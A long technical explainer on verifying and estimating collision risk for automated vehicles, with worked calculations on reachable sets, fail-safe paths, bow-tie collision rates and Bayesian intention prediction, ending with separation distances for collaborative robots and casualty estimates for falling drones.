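Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a car still has some duties when somebody else is at fault. If another car keeps drifting into its lane, the first car must brake or swerve if it can prevent the collision that way without breaking its obligations towards anyone else. It plans the manoeuvre by assuming that the other car will keep moving as it is now. The number of collisions that remain depends on how often other people break RSS's assumptions, and RSS doesn't estimate how often that happens.

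### Predicting every lawful movement

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, aim for a similar guarantee: the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. They call this legal safety. Their method, online verification, checks each planned path while the car is driving. RSS compares distances with formulas for particular kinds of encounter, whereas online verification predicts everywhere other road users could lawfully go and checks that the whole path stays clear of those areas. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, had already tried an earlier version in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

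The prediction consists of reachable sets. A road user's reachable set at time t contains every state (position, speed and heading) that the road user could be in at that time under the stated limits. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) describes how to compute these sets fast enough for a car that replans 50 times a second. The method calculates a simple set for each of several limits and keeps only the states that are in all of them.

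A car that drives at 10 m/s and can accelerate at up to 5 m/s² in any direction would be 30 m further on after 3 s if it kept its speed and direction. Acceleration could move it up to ½ × 5 × 3² = 22.5 m away from that point, so the first set is a circle that extends from 7.5 m to 52.5 m ahead of the car's current position. If the car may drive at no more than 15 m/s, it can get only 42.5 m ahead. Full braking would stop it after 10 m, so if it may not reverse, it will be at least 10 m ahead. The road boundaries cut off most of the circle's width. This leaves a stretch of road from 10 m to 42.5 m ahead, to which the prediction adds the size of the car and the measurement uncertainty.

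Koschi and Althoff take their limits from physics and the international convention on road traffic. These include speed limits with an allowance for speeding, right of way, lane changes, and the distance that following drivers must keep. Designers can switch each rule on or off, and the prediction responds when it detects a violation. Leaving out a traffic rule makes the reachable sets larger than necessary, so the car drives more cautiously but no less safely.

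In a companion paper on fail-safe paths, Pek and Althoff object that RSS cannot give strong guarantees because other drivers may not follow its common-sense rules. The objection also applies to their own method, which relies on people driving lawfully. Scimex's *Could a new algorithm make self-driving cars accident-proof?* also reports this restriction. The reachable sets have the advantage of including every lawful movement, even ones that hardly anybody would make.

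### Keeping an escape path ready

Reachable sets grow quickly. After a few seconds they may cover most of the road ahead, and hardly any complete plan would pass the test. The solution in Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, is to require only that the first part of the plan is safe and that the car can escape from the end of it:

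1. The planner proposes a path, which is usually comfortable and avoids collisions only if the others move as expected.
2. The checker computes all lawful movements of the others and finds the last point on the path from which the car can certainly still escape.
3. From this point it plans a fail-safe path, which brakes or swerves and ends in a state that the car can keep up safely for any length of time, such as standing still in a suitable place.
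4. If this succeeds, the car may drive the first part of the proposed path, with the fail-safe path in reserve.
5. In the next planning cycle the checker tests a new proposal in the same way. If it fails, the car carries on with the last approved path, including the fail-safe path at its end.

The proof is again by induction. The car starts at a standstill, and from then on it either gets a newly approved path or still has the previous one.

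The fail-safe planner tries braking first, but swerving can sometimes avoid a collision when it is too late to stop. Within its limits, the test car needs 21.6 m to stop for a stationary obstacle if it is travelling at 12 m/s, reacts in 0.3 s and brakes at 4 m/s². It needs only about 15 m to move 3.5 m sideways into a free lane, with a sideways acceleration of up to 8 m/s².

### Test drives and results

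Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series, using foam dummies and simulated road users. In one experiment, they replaced the planner with a malicious one that chose random speeds and steered from side to side. The car accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam car in its lane, then followed the fail-safe path and stopped directly in front of the foam car.

In another experiment, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the test car swerved onto the shoulder. When a pedestrian (a foam dummy with simulated movement) stepped into the road, the car moved into the next lane at about 12 m/s and then stopped. The car had no collisions in any of the 127 runs, which shows that a real car can follow the calculated paths. Each check took the computer less than 40 ms. But the researchers set up the scenes themselves and kept the road users' movements within the limits assumed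 in the prediction, so the runs don't show how often real people would exceed those limits.

To find out how often the checker would intervene in ordinary traffic, Pek and Althoff had a person drive a 17 km route near Munich four times on a March afternoon in 2019. They then ran the recorded driving through the checker. On the drive with the most interventions, the checker made 6,157 checks and would have switched to the fail-safe path in 101 of them, or 1.6%. The researchers examined every case by hand:

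| Reason for switching | Checks | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the car in front | 26 | Yes |
| The sensor data were too uncertain | 18 | Yes |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Yes |
| The prediction lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| The software failed to find an existing fail-safe path | 14 | No |
| A vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | No |

A drive took 23 minutes on average, so if the checks were evenly spaced, the 54 unjustified interventions add up to about 12 s. The longest of them lasted 1.75 s and would have slowed the car by about 30%. Pek and Althoff conclude that their method isn't overly conservative. The result is encouraging, but the driver had the right of way on most of the route. The missing right-of-way rules would probably cause more trouble on roads where the car often has to give way.

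Pek, Manzinger and colleagues ran their tests on critical situations recorded in city traffic. The car executed only safe paths, even when its planner ignored other road users. But recorded road users can't react to the tested car, so a replay can't show whether a sudden stop would cause trouble for the driver behind.

### Road users the car cannot see

All these guarantees depend on information about which road users are present. Pek and Althoff assume that the sensors detect road users as soon as they enter the field of view. To account for those outside it, Koschi and Althoff add imaginary road users, or phantoms. Their method places a phantom wherever a lane, cycle path or pavement crosses the edge of the field of view and somebody emerging there could get in the car's way. A phantom vehicle on a crossing road may have any permitted speed, and a phantom pedestrian may also walk in any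 direction. The method then treats phantoms like detected road users.

On the road ahead, the phantom is a stationary vehicle just beyond the visible stretch, so the car must drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. If it can see 50 m, reacts in 0.3 s and brakes at 4 m/s², it can drive at up to about 19 m/s (68 km/h).

Pedestrians are harder to handle because the designers have to decide where pedestrians might emerge. Koschi and Althoff's prediction allows them on pavements and crossings, and in any other areas the designers add. Unless the designers add the road itself, a child who runs out between two parked vans is outside the prediction, and the proof doesn't cover the collision. Adding the road can force cars to pass parked vehicles very slowly. For example, a phantom pedestrian who is 1 m from the car's path and walks at 2 m/s could be in the way after half a second.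 A car right beside the van that reacts in 0.3 s and brakes at 8 m/s² can stop within that time only if it drives at no more than 1.6 m/s (6 km/h). Koopman and colleagues point out that traffic would be gridlocked day and night if cars treated every parked car as hiding a child about to run out.

The assumed speed also matters. In Pek and Althoff's test drives, the assumed top speed for pedestrians was 2 m/s, which many running children exceed. For a car in the school street from the first chapter on this subject, the 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody steps out is a more useful figure, because the car can slow down in proportion to the danger. A method that considers only what is possible can't distinguish that street at noon from that street at midnight unless somebody changes its limits.

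### When brakes, slopes and road surfaces vary

Koopman and colleagues accept the physics of RSS but doubt that anyone can supply the right values for its formula. Intel funded the project, a joint effort to examine and improve RSS, and employed one of the three authors. They calculated safe distances for two cars at 25 m/s with a response time of 0.5 s and different ranges of braking strength. The results run from 1.4 m to 727 m. If the car in front can brake at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²) and the car behind at 0.6 g or more, 40.5 m is enough. If ice may limit the car behind to 0.05 g, the safe distance rises to 695 m.

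Much of this variation comes from the road. On a slope, the car presses less firmly on the surface and gravity pulls it downhill. A road that allows braking at 4 m/s² on the level allows only about 3 m/s² on a 10% descent. In the earlier example, this increases the distance from 56.5 m to 76.7 m. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, a car on the same descent can't slow down. In a bend, the tyres need part of their grip for steering. Grip can also differ between two cars on the same road, for example if the first brakes on a cleared track through the snow and the second is slightly to one side, on ice.

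Cars also differ. Their owners may have fitted stronger brakes or softer tyres, and overheating or a splash of water can weaken the brakes of the car behind just when it needs to brake. In the paper's most extreme case, two cars drive into an icy valley. The first slides down one side and up the other, then slides back and hits the second at the bottom. No following distance that people would accept on a dry summer day would prevent this collision.

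Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small parts, which they call micro-ODDs. One might cover flat, dry motorways at 54 to 56 mph, and another icy roads with steep hills. Each has strict bounds on braking, slope and friction, and engineers prove the safe distance for the worst case within those bounds. For conditions outside all the normal micro-ODDs, the car has a defensive mode, which usually brings it to a stop. Koopman and colleagues reject putting probability distributions for friction and braking into the safe-distance formula, because this would give up much of the benefit of a proof. They also reject using a "worst" value that is only probably the worst, because this hides the uncertainty.

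While driving, the car estimates which part it is in, and it can use prior expectations to do so. For example, if a ball rolls into the street, the car treats a child as likely and slows to a very low speed. If the temperature is near freezing, it can switch to the rules for ice before it reaches a bridge. A new part is worth adding only if it permits a noticeably shorter distance in a common situation and the car can detect when it applies.

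As the paper acknowledges, this may look like moving the uncertainty from one place to another, and to a large extent it is. The proof now guarantees safety only if the car has chosen the right part, and whether it has is again a matter of probability. Still, the remaining question is narrower, because engineers can test how reliably a car recognises ice without also testing every braking manoeuvre.

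Changing from one part to another creates a further problem. A car following at 40 m on a dry road is in a safe state, but if the road turns to ice and the required distance becomes 695 m, that state becomes unsafe. The induction then fails unless the car has already slowed down or dropped back. Koopman and colleagues leave the mathematics of these transitions to future work.

### Excessive caution and the role of IEEE 2846

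Long following distances cause problems in ordinary traffic. The 56.5 m in the first example is a headway of 2.8 s, well above the two-second rule of thumb that some driver assistance systems use. In dense traffic, other drivers may move into such a gap, and the car has to drop back each time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves warn against overly defensive rules. They write that a car that could change lanes only where nobody else had to adjust their speed would block traffic in most societies.

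Evidence is mixed on how cautious these methods are in practice. In Pek and Althoff's recorded drive, fewer than 1% of the checks led to an unjustified intervention. In the comparison by Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, the RSS distance rules gave many false warnings about pedestrians but also missed most of the critical cases. Shortening the distances would reduce the false warnings about pedestrians, but the rules would probably miss even more critical cases. Adjusting the parameters to the situation during operation is more promising.

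IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, covers the assumptions behind RSS and other safety models. It lists the kinds of behaviour by other road users that developers have to consider in common driving situations, such as how hard the car in front might brake or how fast a pedestrian might move. This makes it easier for a regulator to see what a manufacturer has assumed and whether any assumption is missing. The standard doesn't prescribe the values, though, so two cars could both conform to it and still follow at very different distances.

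## Estimating accident rates that change with conditions

A worst-case check guarantees safety only while other road users stay within the assumed limits and the car's sensors detect them. The remaining risk can be estimated as an accident rate, such as the expected number of collisions per minute. The rate has to change during the drive because a dirty camera or heavy rain makes collisions more likely. *ReSonAte* calculates such a rate from a bow-tie diagram, which safety engineers normally use at design time to show how an accident could happen.

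### From a diagram to a calculation

A bow-tie diagram runs from threats on the left, through a "top event" in the middle, to consequences on the right. A threat is an ordinary event that can lead to trouble, and the top event is the loss of control over the hazard. Barriers on the connecting lines are measures that can stop the sequence. For a simulated car that might hit something on the road, the diagram contains:

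- two threats, a pedestrian crossing the road and a slow or stopped vehicle in the lane
- a barrier against both threats, the driving system, which uses a neural network to choose the car's path and speed from camera images
- the top event, in which the car approaches the obstacle too fast
- a barrier after the top event, automatic emergency braking, which uses radar
- the consequence, a collision.

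Engineers often use such diagrams without any numbers, or with fixed probabilities estimated by experts. *ReSonAte* instead attaches a function to each threat and each barrier. The functions depend on the current state s, which consists of the faults present in the car, the conditions around it (such as rain) and the outputs of its run-time monitors. Let r(s) be the rate at which a threat occurs, and let q₁(s), q₂(s) and so on be the probabilities that the barriers in its path fail. The rate at which this threat leads to a collision is then

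collision rate = r(s) × q₁(s) × q₂(s) × …

If there are several threats, their rates add up at the top event.

Suppose threats of all kinds arrive 1.5 times a minute. (The numbers in this example are invented, as are those in the other worked examples below.)

| | Clear weather, sensors working | Blocked camera, heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Threats per minute | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Driving system fails | 10% | 40% |
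| Top events per minute | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Emergency braking fails | 5% | 20% |
| Collisions per minute | 0.0075 | 0.12 |
| Probability of a collision within a minute | 0.75% | 11.3% |

Each barrier fails four times as often in the bad conditions, so the collision rate is 16 times as high. The average time between collisions falls from over two hours to about eight minutes.

The last row converts the rate λ into a probability for a period t:

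P = 1 − e^(−λt).

Over one minute, the probability is close to the rate. Over ten minutes in the bad conditions, λt is 1.2, which can't be a probability, and the formula gives 70%. The formula assumes that the rate stays constant throughout and that one collision doesn't make another more or less likely.

When the car's state is uncertain, the expected collision rate is the average of the rates for each possible state, weighted by that state's probability. If the two columns of the table are equally likely, this is (0.0075 + 0.12) / 2, or about 0.064 collisions a minute. The formula in *ReSonAte* for this case instead averages the top-event rate and the failure probability of the emergency brakes separately, then multiplies the averages. This gives 0.375 × 0.125, or about 0.047, which is a quarter too low because both barriers are weak in the same state. The error doesn't affect the paper's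 car experiment, which treats the state as known.

### How often each barrier fails

The researchers estimated the barriers' probabilities in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. For the driving system's response to other vehicles, they generated 300 scenes with exactly one such threat in each and let the weather and the faults vary. They then counted how often the car ended up approaching the vehicle too fast. If this happened in k of the n scenes with a particular condition, the estimated failure probability is

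(k + 1) / (n + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It gives a failure probability of 20.6% after 20 failures in 100 scenes and about 1% after no failures in 100 scenes, so a barrier never counts as perfect just because it didn't fail in a short test.

The driving system's success depended on seven variables. Six of them were yes-or-no outputs from detectors that looked for blur and blockage in each of the three cameras. The seventh came from a monitor that tries to reconstruct the camera image with a neural network trained on 6,000 familiar images, and treats a large error as a sign of an unfamiliar scene. The six detectors alone have 64 possible combinations of outputs, so 300 scenes provide fewer than five per combination. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of each variable separately and combined the results. For two conditions A and B, the combination reduces to

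P(success | A and B) = P(success | A) × P(success | B) / P(success).

If the driving system succeeds in 90% of all scenes, 80% of scenes with a blurred left camera and 70% of scenes with a blurred right camera, the formula gives a 62% success rate when both are blurred. It assumes that the conditions occur independently, both overall and among the successful scenes. That assumption can't always hold. If success rates were 95% in dry weather and 97% with clean cameras, with the same 90% overall, the formula would give 102% for clean cameras in dry weather.

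Estimating each condition's influence separately also misses effects that appear only when conditions coincide. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams, and illustrates this problem with artificial data. In the example, engineers study how far away a sensor can detect a stationary vehicle that is partly in the car's lane. They make 100 test runs, changing one factor at a time, and find no effect from the other vehicle's angle. When they instead make 96 runs covering all 16 combinations of four factors, they find that the angle matters, but only when the car itself is driving fast. *ReSonAte* varied the conditions together in simulation, but its formula would still miss an interaction like this one.

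### The test in simulation

To test the estimated rates, the researchers let the car drive through 46 scenes with different weather and added faults such as blocked or blurred cameras. They recorded 608 one-minute runs and compared the number of collisions in each run with the average rate the car had estimated. The car averaged 0.829 collisions a minute.

The comparison uses likelihood, the probability a model gives to the results that occurred. Likelihoods over hundreds of runs are tiny, so statisticians use their logarithms, and values closer to zero are better. The changing rate had a log-likelihood of −709.8, compared with −740.7 for a fixed rate of 0.829. The fixed rate was a demanding standard because the researchers calculated it from the test results, and no other fixed rate could have scored higher.

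*ReSonAte* calls the gap of 30.9 a likelihood ratio, but it is a difference between log-likelihoods. The ratio is e^30.9, or about 26 trillion, accumulated over all 608 runs. On average, the changing rate made the observed number of collisions in a single run only about 5% more probable. The test is therefore strong evidence that the conditions affect the collision rate in this simulator, but the estimate is of little use for predicting whether the car will crash in any particular minute.

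The estimates were too high when they exceeded one collision a minute. For an alarm, overestimating is safer than underestimating, but it would make the car stop more often than necessary. The test may also make the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers apparently also used a few of the 46 scenes to estimate the barrier probabilities.

The calculation took 0.3 ms, but the monitors that supply its inputs raised the time for one cycle of the driving software from 24 to 217 ms. Much of the extra load came from the monitor that detects unfamiliar images. At 20 m/s, the car would travel 4.3 m during each cycle instead of 0.5 m. A cycle this long would miss the usual deadlines of tens of milliseconds, so the monitors would have to run faster or less often.

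### The same method underwater

The researchers also applied the method to a simulated underwater robot that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Here, an obstacle closer than 30 m is a threat, and one closer than 5 m is the top event. They estimated the barrier probabilities from 350 simulations with varying obstacle sizes and degrees of thruster failure.

In their example, one thruster drops to 60% efficiency after 45 seconds, and the estimated likelihood of a collision rises to 0.25. The robot's software then redistributes the work among the thrusters, and the likelihood falls to 0.15. A machine that adapts to faults can use the same estimate to trigger a change and to check whether the change helped. However, the researchers had not yet compared these likelihoods with how often the robot actually collides.

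### When barriers fail together

Multiplying the failure probabilities is correct only if the barriers fail independently once the state is known. Rain, for example, makes failures coincide. Werling and colleagues point out that rain both shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the braking distance, so a model that treats these effects separately could underestimate the risk. A bow-tie calculation can account for this if the state includes rain and both barriers have separate failure probabilities for wet conditions, but not for a shared cause that the state leaves out.

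Suppose one obstacle in ten is hard to detect for both the cameras and the radar, and the state has no variable for this. The driving system fails for 55% of the hard obstacles and 5% of the others, which makes 10% overall. Emergency braking would fail for 41% of the hard obstacles and 1% of the others, or 5% overall. These are the overall figures for clear weather in the table, so the formula predicts that both barriers fail for 0.5% of obstacles. The true figure is

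0.1 × 0.55 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 2.3%.

The collision rate is then 0.0345 a minute instead of 0.0075, although both overall failure probabilities were correct. The rate cannot exceed 0.075 because emergency braking fails for only 5% of obstacles. Designers who know nothing about shared causes could use this upper limit, but it is ten times the rate for independent barriers.

The measured failure rate of the second barrier, the emergency brakes, depends on which obstacles engineers test. The brakes fail in 5% of tests on all kinds of obstacles, but in 23% of tests limited to cases where the driving system has already failed, because more than half of those obstacles are hard to detect. Multiplying the driving system's 10% failure rate by 23% gives the correct 2.3%. *ReSonAte* prescribes a better procedure, which is to count collisions per top event. But the simulated top events must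 come about as they would on the road, and the simulator must reproduce whatever makes an obstacle hard to detect. If the simulated radar detects every vehicle equally well, the results won't show that both barriers tend to fail on the same obstacles.

Assuming that sensors fail independently greatly reduces the testing needed to estimate a failure rate. In an example by Werling and colleagues, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect the person. Over 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times, respectively. Their estimated failure probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, matching Laplace's rule. If the sensors fail independently, the car misses a pedestrian with a probability of about 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing only the complete car would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, or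 100 times as many.

But if a shared cause blinds all three sensors in just 1 of 10,000 encounters, the true probability is about ten times the calculated one. A sample of 1,000 encounters would contain no such case about 90% of the time, so the data that seem to support the low figure can hardly be used to test the independence assumption behind it. Werling and colleagues assume independence only as a first step. They then estimate sensor performance separately for each kind of scenario, because a stationary object, for instance, may be harder for several sensors to detect than a moving one. They also keep any factor that affects several sensors in the model, even if its effect on each is weak.

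### Probabilities for rare accidents

Random simulations provide plenty of data on a car that crashes every 72 seconds. For a car fit for public roads, they would produce too few crashes, as Monte Carlo sampling does when collisions are very rare, and Laplace's rule would mostly reflect the sample size. With no failures in 300 scenes, the rule gives a failure probability of 1 in 302, even if the true value is one in a million. *ReSonAte* leaves this problem to future work and suggests steering the simulations towards dangerous combinations of conditions. Researchers would then have to correct for sampling those combinations more often than they occur.

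Another solution is to divide the accident into steps that are each common enough to measure. Werling and colleagues do this before a car goes on sale, with a product much like the one for the bow-tie:

injury rate = rate of the scenario × P(wrong reaction) × P(collision) × P(injury),

where each probability assumes that the preceding steps have happened. For example, another vehicle might cut in sharply once every ten hours. The car reacts too late in 1 of 100,000 such cases, half of the late reactions end in a collision, and 1 in 50 collisions causes a severe injury. The rate is then one severe injury in 100 million hours. Nobody would have to wait for that injury to occur before estimating it.

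Each factor can come from a different source. Engineers can use data from cars already on the road to estimate how often vehicles cut in, but not how well a new sensor will work, because those cars have older sensors. For that, they need development vehicles with the new equipment, and they must stage the rare dangerous cases on a test track. They can estimate the probability of a collision from simulations or simple physics, and the probability of an injury from accident statistics together with crash simulations. The product is no more reliable than its least reliable factor, and a condition that affects several factors, such as speed, must be included in all of them.

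### Predicting what other drivers intend

A bow-tie calculation describes how dangerous driving is in certain conditions. It treats a crossing pedestrian as one of many threats that arrive at some rate, rather than predicting what that particular person will do next. *SINADRA* predicts what individual road users will do by using a Bayesian network to combine clues about their intentions, including clues that appear before anybody changes speed or direction.

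Schneider and colleagues recount that an earlier method from Fraunhofer IESE ignored the road layout, light, weather and traffic rules so that its risk metrics would work in any situation. *SINADRA* adds such features. In *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment*, Reich, Wellstein and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into an open-source program and used it in CARLA to estimate the risk that the car in front brakes. The program has four steps. As a hypothetical example, a car is driving at 15 m/s on a wet road, 12 m behind another car at the same speed.

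1. The program identifies the class of situation, here following a car towards a pedestrian crossing.
2. The Bayesian network estimates whether the driver in front will brake. If somebody is waiting at the crossing, the probability is 60%, and otherwise it is 2%. The camera image makes it 80% likely that somebody is waiting, so the probability of braking is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 48%.
3. The program turns each intention into a range of possible paths. In this case, one driver in ten who brakes does so hard, at 6 m/s², and the others brake gently at 2 m/s².
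4. It rates the risk of these paths. If the car behind reacts after 1 s and can also brake at 6 m/s², it collides only if the driver in front brakes hard. The probability is about 4.8%, and the impact speed is 6 m/s.

If the crossing were clearly empty, the probability of a collision would be 0.2%. The distances, speeds and infinite time to collision are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the person at the crossing. With this warning, the car could drop back before anybody brakes, and 16 m would be enough to avoid the collision.

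The benefit depends on whether the network's probabilities are right for the place where the car drives. Designers can set them from expert knowledge or learn them from local traffic data, but a network built for following other vehicles on a motorway is no use at a school crossing. Patel (2024), in *Learning-based Dynamic Risk Indicators (LADRI) for Risk Prediction in Automated Driving Systems*, identifies further limits in handling intersections, predicting pedestrians' intentions and processing data fast enough. Patel also says that the approach's advantage over simpler methods is still being measured.

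*Stochastic MPC with Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving* (2023) builds on part of the approach by feeding the predicted intentions into a path planner, which keeps the probability of violating its safety constraints below a chosen limit. An emergency braking system handles the remaining violations. The Bayesian network that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance proposed in 2025 also works during operation, but it estimates how well the vehicle's own functions perform. The BMW method also uses Bayesian networks, but mainly to assess a system before its release.

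### Risk indicators learned from data

Building a bow-tie diagram or a Bayesian network requires experts to decide which causes matter, whereas a neural network can learn to rate risk directly from examples. Feth, Akram and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Vehicles of Higher Automation Levels by Deep Learning*, trained one on scenes from the computer game Grand Theft Auto V. The network learned to predict the inverse of time headway from a camera image and a map of how far away things were. The researchers chose this simple metric because more refined ones would have marked fewer scenes as dangerous, so they would have needed many more images.

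The network classified 72.87% of the scenes correctly as critical or uncritical, with a headway of 1.5 s as the boundary. This is barely better than always answering "critical", which would have been right 72.3% of the time because 76,789 of the 106,170 scenes were critical. The network correctly classified 87% of the critical scenes but only 35% of the uncritical ones. These figures include the training scenes, which make up 70% of the total.

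Feth and colleagues attribute much of the error to a mismatch in their data. The program that calculated the correct answers could include a vehicle right beside the car, which the forward-facing camera couldn't capture. They consider the result far from usable for safety-critical purposes and would use such a network only to supplement conventional systems. Correcting the mismatch would help, but even a perfect network of this kind would only reproduce time headway, with all its weaknesses.

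In *LADRI*, Patel and Liggesmeyer (2024) use more information. Their model takes data from radar, laser scanners and other sensors and predicts ratings for severity and controllability, two of the three scales in ISO 26262. They demonstrate it on a car that accelerates unintentionally behind another at 60 km/h, and on one that brakes for no reason with a vehicle close behind. They report that the model captured these changes accurately, but give no accuracy figures. They also acknowledge that neural networks produce ratings without explanations.

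In his dissertation, Patel combines existing criticality metrics, including time to collision, required deceleration and a danger signal from RSS, and compares four kinds of machine-learning model. He trains them on simulated motorway driving with injected faults and finds that metrics for time, distance and impact work best together. The approach may well produce better ratings than a single metric. However, somebody still has to define the classification rules, so it only partly replaces subjective judgement, although Patel presents it as a replacement.

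Unlike a collision rate, a learned rating of severity and controllability leaves out how often an event occurs. A car can use the rating to recognise that a situation is getting worse, but can't compare it with a limit on injuries per hour. That comparison would require tying the ratings to observed frequencies, and simulated frequencies may differ from those on real roads. *Analysis of Risk in Real-World Driving Scenarios*, a thesis on driver assistance, uses recorded city traffic instead. Its algorithm combines the car's own motion data with the tracked movements of nearby road users to identify critical situations, such as crossing traffic, turns at intersections and parked vehicles that block the view.

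## Assessing risk for industrial robots, drones and ships

Most of the methods described so far were developed for cars, which often have only a second or two to react. An industrial robot works in a known space and can almost always stop without endangering anyone. A drone that loses power can't stop, and it endangers people on the ground. A ship may need minutes to avoid an accident, but it also has minutes to calculate. The three machines also differ in how much of their risk can be calculated from equations of motion.

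### Robots that share a workspace with people

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard's 2011 edition didn't address robots that work alongside people, and that a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, filled the gap in 2016. The standard's second part, ISO 10218-2, covers complete robot installations. Its 2025 edition includes some of the specification and puts the formulas for safe distances in a binding annex.

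One of the specification's methods is speed and separation monitoring. A sensor measures the distance between the robot and the nearest person, and the robot must slow down or stop before this falls below the protective separation distance. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) lists the terms of the formula, which for constant speeds amounts to

S = v(r + s) + ur + b + c.

- v(r + s) is how far a person moving at speed v gets while the robot reacts (r) and stops (s).
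- ur is how far the robot, moving at speed u, gets before its brakes act.
- b is the robot's stopping distance.
- c allows for errors in both measured positions and for how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and then stops in 0.3 s, with 0.2 m for c. (Apart from the walking speed, these numbers are invented, as are those in the other worked examples.) If the robot brakes evenly, its stopping distance is 0.15 m, and

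S = 1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09 m.

The person's own movement accounts for 64 of the 109 cm. Better brakes would shorten both the robot's path and the time the person has to come closer. If the robot stopped in 0.1 s, the total distance would fall to 67 cm.

The 1.6 m/s is the default for systems that don't measure how fast people move. Like the braking limits in RSS, it is an assumption about how others behave. If a person were running at 3 m/s, the robot would need to keep a distance of 1.65 m. A system that detects that the person is standing still could reduce the distance to 0.45 m, but this is enough only if the person doesn't step forward during the 0.4 s the robot needs to stop.

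*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* also gives a distance of 0.236 m for a commercial arm, the UR10e, at 5 m/s, excluding the allowances for intrusion and for the person's position. This looks too short because the calculation assumes the arm stops in 0.1 s over 5 cm, but an arm braking evenly from 5 m/s would cover 25 cm in that time. The total would then be about 0.44 m.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

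*Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) uses the same condition in reverse, to find the robot's highest allowed speed at the current distance. If the robot in the example always brakes at the same rate, it may move at up to 0.65 m/s when the person is 80 cm away and up to 0.23 m/s at 50 cm. At 36 cm it must be standing still.

Many installations use a simpler scheme. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes three zones around a robot, which runs at full speed, slows down or stops depending on which zone a person is in. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), the robot's speed increases linearly from zero at the edge of the inner zone to normal at the edge of the outer one. The method tracks where people stand over time, proposes new zones,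 and compares them with the old ones on cost, cycle time and floor space.

A limit that moves with the arm can save working time. If an arm reaches 1.3 m, a fixed stop zone around its base has to extend 1.3 + 1.09 = 2.39 m. A worker standing 2 m from the base stops the robot even while the arm points the other way. If this adds a 3 s stop to every 10 s cycle, each cycle takes 13 s and output falls by 23%. With a limit based on the distance to the arm, the robot could keep working at full speed.

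*Safe physical HRI* (2019) tested a KUKA arm with a depth camera that measured the distances between pairs of points on the person and the robot. Using these distances restricted the robot less than a stop zone around its base. However, the test used a mock task, and the gain in a factory depends on how often people come near the robot. The camera could also misjudge the distance when something blocked its view of the person.

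### Limiting the force of contact

ISO/TS 15066 also permits robots to touch people if the force and pressure stay below tabulated limits. The method, power and force limiting, caps the robot's speed according to its mass and shape. In a simple model, the part of the body that the robot hits acts like a spring of stiffness k. A robot with an effective mass m and a speed v then produces a peak force of

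F = v√(mk).

With a force limit of 150 N, a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and an effective mass of 4 kg, the robot may move at up to 0.47 m/s. If the effective mass is 16 kg, the speed limit is 0.24 m/s. The robot doesn't need to detect the person, but if it doesn't, it has to move slowly all the time. A low speed also gives little protection from a sharp tool.

*Safe physical HRI* combined the two methods. The robot worked at normal speed until the person came within 1.58 m, then slowed to a speed that is safe for contact, so it could keep working beside them instead of stopping.

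Neither method estimates the probability of an injury. They don't need to, because a stationary robot is rarely dangerous, so the robot can always fall back on stopping, which only delays the work. The distance check also works regardless of where the robot's instructions came from, even if a language model wrote the plan. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that the first part of the 2025 standard excludes service robots for the public and applications with mobile platforms, where people and surroundings are less predictable than in a factory cell.

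### Drones and the people below them

For a drone, the main question is who would be underneath if it fell. NASA researchers proposed a way to estimate this during flight in 2017, as part of a project on traffic management for small drones. Ancel, Capristan and colleagues, in *Real-time Risk Assessment Framework for Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM)*, divide the estimate into four steps:

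1. A Bayesian network, similar to those for road traffic, estimates the probability of a crash from the battery, satellite reception, radio link and wind.
2. A simulation of many possible falls, with varying wind and air resistance, predicts the area where the drone might land.
3. The expected number of casualties follows from how many people are in that area and what shelter they have.
4. A table combines the crash probability and the consequences into a low, medium or high risk.

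The third step requires the casualty area, which is the patch of ground where the falling drone would hit anybody standing there. For people in the open, it is

A = (w + 2R)(L + H / tan γ + 2R),

where w and L are the drone's width and length, R and H are a person's radius and height, and γ is the angle at which the drone comes down. A drone that falls at a shallow angle passes through more space at body height, so its casualty area is larger. For a drone of 1 by 1 m falling at 45° and people 1.8 m tall with a radius of 0.3 m, the area is 1.6 × 3.4 = 5.44 m². If there is one person for every 10 m², the expected number of casualties is 0.54.

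Now suppose the drone is equally likely to hit a lawn or an office building of the same size, each with one person per 10 m². The roof protects most people inside, so the casualty area there is only 0.5 m². The expected number of casualties is

0.5 × 5.44 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30.

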